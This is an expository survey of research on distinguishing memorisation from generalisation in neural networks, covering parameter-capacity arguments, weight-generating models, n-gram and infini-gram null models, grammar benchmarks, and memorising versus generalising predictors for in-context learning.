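Suppose a network with 10 million parameters gets 90% of randomly chosen sums right. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 2.6% of the sums, and even at 16 bits only about 11%, so it is not using a full table. This holds whatever was in the training data, so the argument is useful for language models, whose training text is often secret. When researchers know the test items were held out of training, they don't need this argument to rule out an exact table, because the table would have no answers to those items.

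But the argument treats the sums as 10^8 unrelated facts, and any relation between them allows a smaller table. Ignoring the order of the two numbers halves it. The network also has room for a nearest-neighbour table of the million training pairs. Recording which pairs are in the table adds about 8 bits per entry, bringing the total to about 6 million parameters. This table gets only 6% of held-out sums right, but better interpolation would raise the figure. Fitting a flat plane through three nearby sums, plotted as heights above the grid of pairs, would give every sum exactly, as long as the three pairs did not lie on one line. Counting parameters can't rule out a table with this kind of interpolation, and for addition such a table would hardly differ from having learned to add, since a plane that reproduces every sum is itself a way of adding.

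The test is cleaner on a task where the answers to neighbouring problems don't help predict each other. Song and Ye used modular division, in which a divided by b is the number whose product with b leaves remainder a when divided by a fixed prime. If the prime is 7, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves remainder 3. Changing either number by one can move the answer almost anywhere. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on half of the possible pairs. With the prime 113, that is 6,328 pairs. Storing their answers would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the capacity Song and Ye had measured.

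For several primes, the smallest networks that got nearly all the training and held-out pairs right had slightly fewer parameters than storing the training table would need, so they had apparently learned something more compact than the table. The margin is small and the capacity figure is a lower bound, so their success on the held-out pairs is stronger evidence.

A network with enough capacity to store a lookup table doesn't necessarily use one, either. Somewhat larger networks, with more than enough capacity for the training pairs, did well on held-out pairs at least as early as on the training pairs. Only still larger networks consistently memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye timed how long networks of each size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Across ten primes, the size at which memorising became faster than generalising closely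 tracked the size at which grokking began, though it was typically about 48% larger.

Storage is the right explanation for some correct answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts that they can't work out, such as the year an institution was founded, and left out anything computable, such as arithmetic on years. Even after a founding year has been narrowed down to 500 candidates, specifying it takes about 9 more bits. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models answered no more of these questions correctly than older ones of the same size, although Li notes that a small recent model can match one ten times larger from three years earlier on ordinary benchmarks. This suggests that the benchmark gains didn't come from storing more facts overall. They could still come from contamination,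 because a newer model could use the same capacity to store more test answers. Claims that a model memorised something also need a matched baseline. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) found that 55–90% of the sequences earlier methods had labelled as memorised were consistent with merely being common.

### Networks that generate networks

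Retrieval explains some published results. Several research groups took the kind of generative model used for images and trained it on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a trained network's weights, to generate weights for new neural networks. Many of the generated networks performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, so the generators might have learned general principles of what makes a set of weights work. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked four of these methods by finding the training checkpoint closest to each generated network.

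The researchers measured the straight-line distance between the two networks' lists of weights. This measure can make a reordered copy look like a new network, because reordering the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, changes the list but not what the network computes. One of the four generators, G.pt, had trained on reordered copies, so for G.pt the researchers tried every possible reordering of the training checkpoints before picking the nearest.

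In three of the four methods, the generated checkpoints were much closer to a training checkpoint than training checkpoints were to each other. HyperDiffusion, for example, generates networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape. 94.4% of these networks were within a distance of 10 of a training checkpoint, while no two training checkpoints were less than 50 apart. The shapes they encoded were also nearly identical to those of the nearest training checkpoints.

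Networks with similar weights can behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared behaviour. Their second null model adds random noise to the weights of a training checkpoint. For the image classifiers, they measured a network's novelty by how little its mistakes on the test set overlapped with those of any training checkpoint. They chose the amount of noise so that the noisy copies were about as novel as the generated networks, then compared accuracy. For the same three methods, the noisy copies were about as accurate as the generated networks, and sometimes more accurate. Changing the generator's size, training time or regularisation didn't produce more novel networks without making them worse.

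The fourth method, p-diff, did beat the noisy copies, so a table with added noise could not explain its results. Its 300 training checkpoints all came from consecutive steps of a single training run, and its generated weights clustered around their average. The researchers therefore tried a third null model, which averages 16 randomly chosen training checkpoints. This closely matched p-diff in accuracy and novelty, so a table with interpolation could explain p-diff's results.

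### Answers that nobody had written

A lookup table can only return answers that existed when it was filled. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

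A nearest-neighbour table would not have produced the proof either. A proof checker accepts only an exact match, and a published argument that almost fits proves a different theorem. The nearest relative in this case is Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing the proof as a descendant of that argument. Stepanov's argument relies on a property called multiplicity, and it is hard to find an equivalent among the whole numbers, so nobody could simply copy the argument across.

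Claude may well have recalled many of the published results behind the proof from its training data, but it could not have recalled the complete argument that joins them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge did some of the joining himself. He chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, and by his account Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end. Lookup therefore cannot explain what the two achieved together, though the division of credit between them rests on his description.

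The proof reveals very little about how the network found it. The checkers examined a finished file, which could have come from a general grasp of number theory or from a long search through combinations of remembered techniques. It is also not yet clear how far the argument departs from earlier ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title mocks the idea that language models only recombine text, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

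## How much of a language model's behaviour do counts of short word sequences explain?

A lookup table of whole passages is little use for continuing ordinary text, because most passages are new, even though most of the short sequences inside them are not. An n-gram model stores how often each short sequence of tokens occurs in the training text and predicts the next token from those counts alone. It has no grammar and no description of the situation the text describes, so it is a natural null model for claims about what a network has learned from text.

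### Counting and backing off

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The model takes the last n − 1 tokens of the text so far, known as the context, and estimates the probability of a next token w as

P(w | context) = count(context followed by w) / count(context).

Take a corpus of three short sentences, in which every word and full stop is a token:

*the cat sat on the mat . the dog sat on the rug . the cat saw the dog .*

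"The" occurs six times, and "cat" follows it twice, so a 2-gram (or bigram) model gives "cat" a probability of 2/6 after "the". A 3-gram (or trigram) model predicts each token from the previous two. After "on the", it gives "mat" and "rug" a probability of 1/2 each and "cat" a probability of 0.

Longer contexts are more informative but also rarer. If the text so far is "the dog saw the", a 4-gram model has no prediction, because "dog saw the" never occurs in the corpus. The usual remedy is back-off, which drops the earliest token and uses the shorter context. "Saw the" occurs once, followed by "dog", so "dog" gets a probability of 1. That is far too high for a single occurrence, so smoothing moves some of the probability to words that never follow "saw the" in the corpus. If smoothing takes 0.4 from "dog" and divides it among "cat", "mat" and "rug" according to how often they follow "the",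 "dog" keeps 0.6, "cat" gets 0.2, and "mat" and "rug" get 0.1 each.

Most n-gram models stop at about n = 5, because a table of longer sequences becomes enormous. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by replacing the table with the corpus itself and a list of every position in it, sorted by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a sequence are next to one another in the list, so the program can count a sequence of any length by finding the first and the last. The paper's ∞-gram model predicts the next word from the longest ending of the text so far that occurs in the corpus. In the toy example that ending is "saw the", and the model predicts "dog" with certainty because it does no smoothing.

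Liu and colleagues built an ∞-gram model from 360 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents that overlapped heavily with the test passages. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching context was at least 15 tokens long, the ∞-gram model did so in more than 75% of cases. It was good at common phrases and at finishing words that span several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", but poor at facts, such as the first token of a name. Predicting 47% of these tokens correctly is therefore not evidence that a network does more than match long sequences.

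The counts and the networks also succeed on different tokens. Where the language model Llama-2 gave the actual token a very low probability, the ∞-gram model still predicted it correctly in more than 20% of cases. Mixing predictions from the two kinds of model reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by up to 73%. So the counts contain information that the networks' predictions lack, though some of it may come from documents the networks never trained on.

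### Matching a network's predictions, mistakes included

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether a network behaves like a table of counts. Nguyen (2024) compared the two directly in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* by checking how often simple count-based rules make the same prediction as a transformer, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and either keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows exactly those words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard that matches any one word, so it also counts what follows "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". Seven tokens allow several hundred different rules.

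For every position in a held-out text, Nguyen computed each rule's prediction and selected the rule whose prediction was closest to the network's. In one children's story, the text so far ended in "Roxy loved to". The selected rule matched a full stop, followed by any word, then "loved to". Both the rule and the network predicted "play", but the next word was "climb".

Nguyen trained one network on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and a larger one on Wikipedia. The table gives the share of positions where the rule and the network had the same most probable token.

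| How the rule is chosen | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest match, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The best context length at each position | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The best rule of any kind at each position | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the fixed rule is an alternative to the network for predicting text, because the other two rows can't be computed without first seeing the network's prediction. Nguyen likewise calls the best rule a description of the network and not an explanation, since explaining the network's predictions would require stating in advance which rule applies and why.

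Choosing afterwards can inflate agreement without limit. If the rule set contained one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each of which always predicted its own word, the best rule would agree with the network 100% of the time. Nguyen's answer is to compare the full set of probabilities as well as the top choice. He uses the total variation distance,

distance = ½ × the sum over all tokens of |p − q|,

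where p and q are the probabilities that the network and the rule give to a token. It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. A rule that always predicts one word has a distance of at least 0.5 from a network that is evenly split between two. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the rules do capture more than the top choice. But some of that fall is automatic, because adding rules can never increase the distance to the closest one. Applying the same selection to rules counted from a shuffled corpus would show how much.

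The agreement also does little to explain why one network is more accurate than another. In a separate comparison on TinyStories, increasing the network from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 63.2% to 66.9%, while agreement with the best rule stayed at about 79%. During training, the network's predictions first became more like those of the rules with short contexts, then moved away from them while still approaching those of the rules with six or seven tokens of context. Short sequences evidently explain more of a network's behaviour early in training than later.

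### Grammar tests that counts can pass

Linguists have long argued over whether a learner could pick up grammar from word sequences. Their standard example is the English yes/no question. English speakers turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" by moving the "is" of the main clause to the front. A learner who moved the first "is" instead would say "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?"

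Reali and Christiansen (2005) reported that a bigram model trained on speech to children gave the correct question a higher probability than the wrong one. The model doesn't need to represent clauses to do this, because the wrong version contains "who hungry", which people rarely say, where the correct one has "who is". Kam and colleagues (2008) confirmed the result for that type of sentence but found that the model did badly on related questions in English and Dutch, so the word-pair counts did not capture the rule that the original items were meant to test.

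The same problem affects larger tests. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of sentences generated from templates. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A 5-gram model scored 61.2%, the language model GPT-2 81.5% and individual people 88.6%. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, scored 69.8% after training on 83 million tokens. The 5-gram model was trained on 3.1 billion, so the LSTM's higher score can't be due to more training text.

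Warstadt and colleagues conclude that local word counts are probably not enough to solve the test as a whole, but the gap between the 5-gram model and GPT-2 varies widely by grammatical phenomenon. On agreement between a pronoun and its noun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", the 5-gram model scored 47.9% and GPT-2 99.6%. On irregular verb forms, such as "broke" and "broken", the scores were 79.5% and 84.1%, so GPT-2's score on these is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. When an adjective increased the distance between a determiner and its noun, as in "that nice man", the 5-gram model's accuracy fell by an average of 35 points, while the neural networks' fell by 3 to 5. Success on items with the adjective is therefore much better evidence that a network has learned agreement.

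Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) ran a better-matched comparison in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They trained two 5-gram models on the same material as BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about five million words of the kind of speech children hear. One 5-gram model was trained on the words and the other on their parts of speech. The team tested all three models on BLiMP and on Zorro, a similar test with a simpler vocabulary. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sentence types and about a third of BLiMP's 67.

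This success is more limited than it sounds, because it counts a win by either of two models, and each alone beat BabyBERTa on only 8 of the 23 types. Averaged over all of Zorro, BabyBERTa scored 78.9%, the word model 63.4% and the part-of-speech model 57.6%. The researchers also report a combined score of 83.4%, which accepts a pair if either 5-gram model got it right, but they warn that this is not a fair comparison. Two models guessing at random would score 75% by that method. Two models with these averages and unrelated errors would score about 84%, so the combined score adds no information beyond the separate averages.

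The researchers also wrote simple rules by hand, one for each sentence type, which scored 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. For one type, the rule was to choose the sentence whose third-last word is "the". These scores show that the templates are so uniform that a model could score very highly without any knowledge of sentence structure. However, the researchers could see the test items when they wrote the rules, so a learner might not find such rules.

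The same researchers also used sentence pairs from a linguistics journal and a textbook, which are more varied and so should make a better test. On these pairs, a trigram model did about as well as BabyBERTa once they adjusted its scores for sentence length and word frequency. But this trigram model was trained on 100 million words, about twenty times as much text as the original BabyBERTa, so the result doesn't show that counting works as well as the network when both have the same data.

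In *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019) predicted how acceptable people would find sentences written by learners of English. Predictions based on a smoothed 4-gram model correlated with the human ratings at 0.528, and those based on a neural network at 0.527. Both sets of predictions also used a count of spelling mistakes, which was a strong predictor by itself, so the scores may be similar partly because of this shared component.

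### Counts taken from the prompt

All these null models count sequences in the training text. A language model can also pick up a pattern that appears only in its prompt. In that case, the suitable null model counts sequences in the prompt.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests neural networks on strings produced by random symbol-generating machines. Each machine has between 4 and 12 hidden states. In each state it emits one of a few permitted symbols at random, and the symbol determines the next state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the network has to predict each next symbol. None of the test machines appeared in training, so a network could not rely on having memorised them.

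To predict well, a network could work out the hidden machine. It could also just find the earlier places in the prompt where the last two symbols occurred together and count what came next, as a 3-gram model does. Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of several simpler methods, using the same total variation distance as Nguyen:

- a small network that saw only the frequencies of symbols in the prompt, overall and after the last one and two symbols, and learned how to weight them: 0.16
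- the 3-gram model: 0.21
- a standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the hidden machine: 0.31
- the true probabilities: 0.36

The transformer was closer to the 3-gram model than to the truth, so it must have made many of the same errors as the 3-gram model. A transformer with only two layers was closer to the 2-gram model (0.20) than to the 3-gram model (0.25). The researchers also found a matching mechanism in an 8-layer transformer. Two of its layers passed forward the identity of the preceding symbols, and a later layer gave most weight to whatever had followed the same pair of symbols earlier in the prompt. That later layer didn't appear to favour symbols that the machine had emitted from the same hidden state.

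This is stronger evidence than Nguyen's best-rule figures, because the 3-gram model and the reweighting network make their predictions without using the transformer's. But it applies to fairly limited conditions. The transformers compared here had trained on 2,500 prompts, and transformers with enough training data predicted the true probabilities better than the n-gram models did. The distances also cover only the first 100 symbols of prompts that averaged about 380, and there is less evidence early in a prompt for working out the machine.

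Counting what followed the last two symbols is a general procedure that works even on machines that weren't in the network's training data, so a close match to the 3-gram model doesn't mean that the transformer memorised anything from training. The in-prompt 3-gram model can serve as a null model for the claim that a network infers hidden states, but not for the claim that it has learned a procedure that covers new cases.

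### Invented languages, and what a search for copies can exclude

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues used n-gram search to argue that models had done more than copy or recombine familiar text. They described made-up languages in ordinary English, without examples, and asked the models to write in them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, 50 times on each task.

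Researchers used the infini-gram program to search eight large training corpora for distinctive phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about zero marking the boundary between words, which occurred a few times in unrelated documents. They also gave the ∞-gram model 12 versions of the prompts for two translation tasks and checked whether its most probable next token belonged to the correct answer. It did for one version, and for none when the order of the tokens in the answer counted.

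The phrase search is good evidence against word-for-word copying from those corpora. The ∞-gram model's failure does not rule out Nguyen's rules with gaps and wildcards, or counts taken from the prompt. An ∞-gram model uses only the longest ending of the prompt that it can find in the corpus. For an unusual prompt that ending is very short, so the model uses almost none of the instructions.

In the task where the models had to write a story in a language built from rare letter pairs, the prompt listed the pairs, so there is a serious possibility that the models copied them. Zimmerman and colleagues ran a control in which the prompt gave the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. In the invented language, the listed pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story and 71% in OLMo's. In the control, the figures were 0.2% and 0.6%. A program that simply repeated unusual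 material from its prompt would have used the pairs in both conditions. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the control can't show which part of the instructions made the difference. Llama, the only model without training to follow instructions, hardly used the pairs in either condition.

In the translation tasks, the models had to combine at least 15 instructions about vocabulary, tense, word order and more. On the easier task, all of them came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. But random strings are a weak null model, because a program that only made the word substitutions listed in the prompt would probably beat them too.

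The harder task requires an answer that consists mainly of digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen also got some answers exactly right, which a program that skipped instructions could not do. But its developers have not published its training data, so the search may have missed text it was trained on. Zimmerman and colleagues chose OLMo because its training data are public, but it showed no detectable success on this task. They also report that during pilot tests ChatGPT seemed to recall part of one of their rules weeks later. They think it very unlikely that their tasks leaked into any model's training data before the main experiment, but they can't exclude it.

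## Has a model that learns from its prompt memorised its training tasks?

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model may have worked out the task from the examples, or it may have recognised a task from training. When researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks, they know every training task, so they can calculate exactly what the network would predict in either case.

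Each training sequence comes from one task, such as flipping one coin. Task diversity is the number of different tasks in training. A test for memorisation has to include coins that were not used in training, because a network that had memorised every training coin would also predict held-out sequences from those coins well.

### Two predictions for one coin

Suppose experimenters draw two coins at random from all possible biases and get coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. They train a network on flips of both coins, equally often, then prompt it with three heads and a tail.

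The memorising predictor treats the training coins as the only ones that exist. The 0.8 coin produces this prompt with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The 0.8 coin therefore has a 94.1% chance of being the source, and the probability that the next flip is heads is

0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765.

This is Bayesian averaging, which weights each possible task by how well it explains the prompt and by its prior, meaning its probability before any evidence. The generalising predictor does the same calculation over the whole distribution that the training tasks came from. If every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the average simplifies to

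(heads + 1) / (flips + 2) = 4/6 = 0.667.

A network that gives heads a probability of 0.69 is about a quarter of the way from the generalising predictor to the memorising one. But a single short prompt is poor evidence, because a network that repeated the observed frequency of heads would output 0.75 and appear to be mostly memorising. Longer prompts from a new coin separate the predictors better. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 0.8 coin and gives 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives 0.598.

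The memorising predictor can do more than a lookup table of sequences, because it can handle a sequence it has never seen. Its only limitation is that it can't represent a coin that wasn't in training.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

The comparison began with Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In their experiments, each task is a list of weights w, and the prompt contains pairs of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise. The network has to predict the output for a new input. Both predictors estimate w from the prompt and apply it to that input. With training tasks w₁ to w_M and noise of variance σ², the estimates are:

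memorising: ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

generalising: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the prompt's inputs, one per row, y holds its outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The generalising formula is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line or plane and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. When each input is a single number, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

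For example, take training slopes of −1 and 2, a noise variance of 0.25, and a prompt with the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). The total squared error is 5 for the slope 2 and 20 for the slope −1, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on 2, even though it fits badly. Ridge regression gives a slope of 5/5.25 ≈ 0.95. For a new input of 3, the memorising predictor predicts about 6 and ridge regression predicts about 2.9.

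Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with eight weights and varied the number of tasks. Up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions became closer to those of ridge regression, and they did far better on new tasks than the memorising predictor. This is surprising because training is meant to reduce error on the training tasks, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on those tasks.

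The researchers then trained the networks on more sequences without adding tasks. This moved the networks towards memorising if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression if it was above. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which fits the idea that limited capacity discourages memorisation.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks had stored the tasks imprecisely, so that each stored task also covered similar new ones. They built a blurred memorising predictor, which replaces each stored task with a cloud of tasks around it, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. This is a much stronger null model than the exact memorising predictor, but the network still beat it at moderate task diversity. The choice of task diversity matters because, as the number of stored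 tasks grows, the gaps between them shrink and the memorising predictor itself approaches ridge regression. At the threshold the two still differed greatly on new tasks, so the comparison was informative.

Even a network that matches the generalising predictor may be limited to one family of tasks. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analyses training tasks whose weights lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces. A transformer trained on diverse tasks of this kind can handle new combinations of the directions it has seen, but not tasks that need a new direction. For instance, if no training task used the third input number, success on new tasks that also ignore it would not show whether the network can handle tasks that depend on it.

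### How training moves a network between the predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extended the comparison to three settings:

- In the urn setting, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn with at least eight types of ball. This is the coin example with more outcomes.
- In linear regression, the predictors are the two described above.
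- In classification, the network labels a noisy item. The memorising predictor compares the item with stored items from training and ignores the prompt's examples, while the generalising predictor relies on the labels of similar items in the prompt.

The networks trained on few tasks soon behaved like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalised first and then began to memorise with further training, so testing only the final network would miss the generalising stage.

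Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the network's output as a mixture:

prediction = p × memorising + (1 − p) × generalising.

Choosing a separate p for every network and training time would fit almost anything between the two predictors. They instead calculated p from the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code together with any table it needs. The memorising predictor has to carry a table of every training task, so its complexity grows with task diversity. Early in training, N is small and the complexity term favours generalising. As N grows, the lower error of the memorising predictor counts for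 more.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, once for each set of 11 training runs. They used 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time for fitting and kept the rest for testing. In the linear regression setting, the mixture explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. In all three settings, p correlated at 0.98 or higher with the network's measured position between the two predictors.

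The fit leaves out the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network well, and it covers only sequences from training tasks. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers also had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about high task diversity. In the urn setting, they found that networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising, and that the time to switch grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. The threshold could then simply mark the point where memorising takes longer than the experiment. However, Raventós and colleagues had trained their small networks four times as long, for two million steps, and the threshold did not move. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also reports that error on new tasks rises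 during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. But a finite run can't show that a network would never memorise, and Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula allows the switching time to become practically infinite when the two predictors give nearly the same output.

### Generalising without special machinery

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) tests whether matching ridge regression on new tasks shows that a network has built an internal procedure for regression. The test uses kernel regression, which predicts the answer to a new prompt as a weighted sum of training answers. The weights depend on a fixed formula for the similarity between prompts, so the method learns no internal representations.

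As the number of training prompts increased, the kernel method first learned the average training task, then came close to ridge regression, and finally moved towards the memorising predictor. Turnbull and Simon ran it on up to 50,000 prompts and relied on theory for larger numbers. They explain the sequence by showing that ridge regression is approximately a simplified version of the memorising predictor that uses the average and spread of the training tasks but not the exact position of each task. On this account, a network that generalises has underfitted, meaning that it has not yet learned everything in its training data that would lower its error. Raventós and colleagues had argued that underfitting was not the full explanation, because training proceeded clearly differently below and above their threshold.

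Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, and found that removing the finer detail from the training tasks, while keeping their number the same, substantially delayed memorisation. They conclude that the tasks' resemblance to a normal distribution matters, rather than their number. Their kernel results show that the ability to solve new tasks isn't evidence of a specialised internal procedure, since a method with no learned representations has it too. These results don't weaken the evidence that the transformers have this ability.

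### Four predictors for Markov chains

Two predictors are not enough when the network may also use different statistics of the prompt. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced four predictors for Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same four in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* to study two-layer transformers trained on chains with ten states.

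| | Counts single states | Counts neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predicts each state as often as it occurs in the prompt | Predicts whatever has followed the current state in the prompt |
| Memorising | Uses state frequencies to identify the training chain, then applies its stored probabilities | Uses pairs to identify the training chain, then applies its stored probabilities |

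The generalising predictor that counts pairs is a bigram model of the prompt.

Early in training, almost every network was closest to the generalising predictor that counts single states. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network then began to memorise, identifying the chain from single states at first and then gradually from pairs. With more chains, it switched abruptly to the generalising predictor that counts pairs. It should eventually memorise after this stage too, unless there are more than about 7,000 chains. That threshold is extrapolated from how quickly the time before memorisation grew as chains were added. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that the networks memorised gave about 5,000.

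Gibson and colleagues found evidence that the lower threshold depends on whether the part of the network that generalises from pairs learns faster than the part that memorises. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed learning in the generalising part, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

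They also looked inside the networks. In the memorising networks, the second attention layer averaged information about all the pairs into one summary of which chain had produced the prompt. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from a sequence produced by another chain, the network predicted according to that other chain. The generalising networks instead found earlier occurrences of the current state and used what came next to make their predictions. This internal evidence is useful because outputs alone can be ambiguous. With many training chains, for example, both predictors that count single states are close to a uniform guess, so a network can resemble both. The summary doesn't prove memorisation, though, because a simplified network built around the same mechanism generalised when it had a large enough summary and enough training chains.

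### Compression beyond what the grammar allows

A network may memorise particular strings as well as tasks. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) detected this with an invented grammar whose exact probabilities they knew. The grammar has six categories of ten words each. Every sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or the end. This allows 2 million sentences, all equally likely.

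As in the estimates of storage capacity, less probable sentences take more bits to encode. A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to 60 words at each of six positions, so it needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in training, needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits for every grammatical sentence, which is the perfect-generalisation baseline. If training sentences take fewer than 20.93 bits on average, the model must contain some information about which sentences it was trained on.

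The training set contained half of all the grammatical sentences, so a perfect memoriser would have a loss of log₂(10⁶) = 19.93 bits on each of them, only one bit below the 20.93 bits of a perfect generaliser. Memorisation can have a much larger effect on unseen sentences. If a model gives 90% of its probability to the training half and 10% to the other half, spread evenly within each, its loss is 20.08 bits on training sentences and 23.25 bits on unseen ones. The training loss is 0.85 bits below the perfect generaliser's, and the loss on unseen sentences is 2.32 bits above it.

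Wang and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes for a million steps. At first, loss on training and unseen sentences fell together towards the baseline in all three, so the networks were learning the grammar before memorisation became noticeable. In the smallest network, loss stayed near the baseline. In the two larger ones, it later fell below the baseline on training sentences and rose above it on unseen sentences, most strongly in the largest. By the end, the largest network gave almost every sampled training sentence a higher probability than the unseen sentences. Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence against the view that a model starts to generalise only after it has filled its capacity with stored examples.

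A loss above the baseline does not rule out memorisation, because a network that stored a few sentences but learned the grammar poorly would still have a high average loss. The baseline is useful because it separates two possible causes of a gap between training and unseen sentences. Loss on training sentences may have fallen below what the grammar can explain, or loss on unseen sentences may have risen. Comparing the two losses alone doesn't show which happened.

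### Why large language models are harder to test

None of these calculations transfers directly to a large language model. The memorising predictor requires a list of training tasks, and the generalising predictor requires the distribution they came from. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone measure their diversity. There is also no equivalent of the 20.93-bit baseline, because no one knows how many bits a perfect model of English would need to encode a sentence.

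Learning from a prompt can be ambiguous even in a task as simple as predicting coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested several open language models on this task. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Those without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. When the prompt included flips, the models' predictions changed roughly in line with Bayesian updating, though the best fit gave older flips less weight. The researchers had to measure the starting bias and fit the discount on older flips from the models' behaviour, because they could not derive either from the training data.

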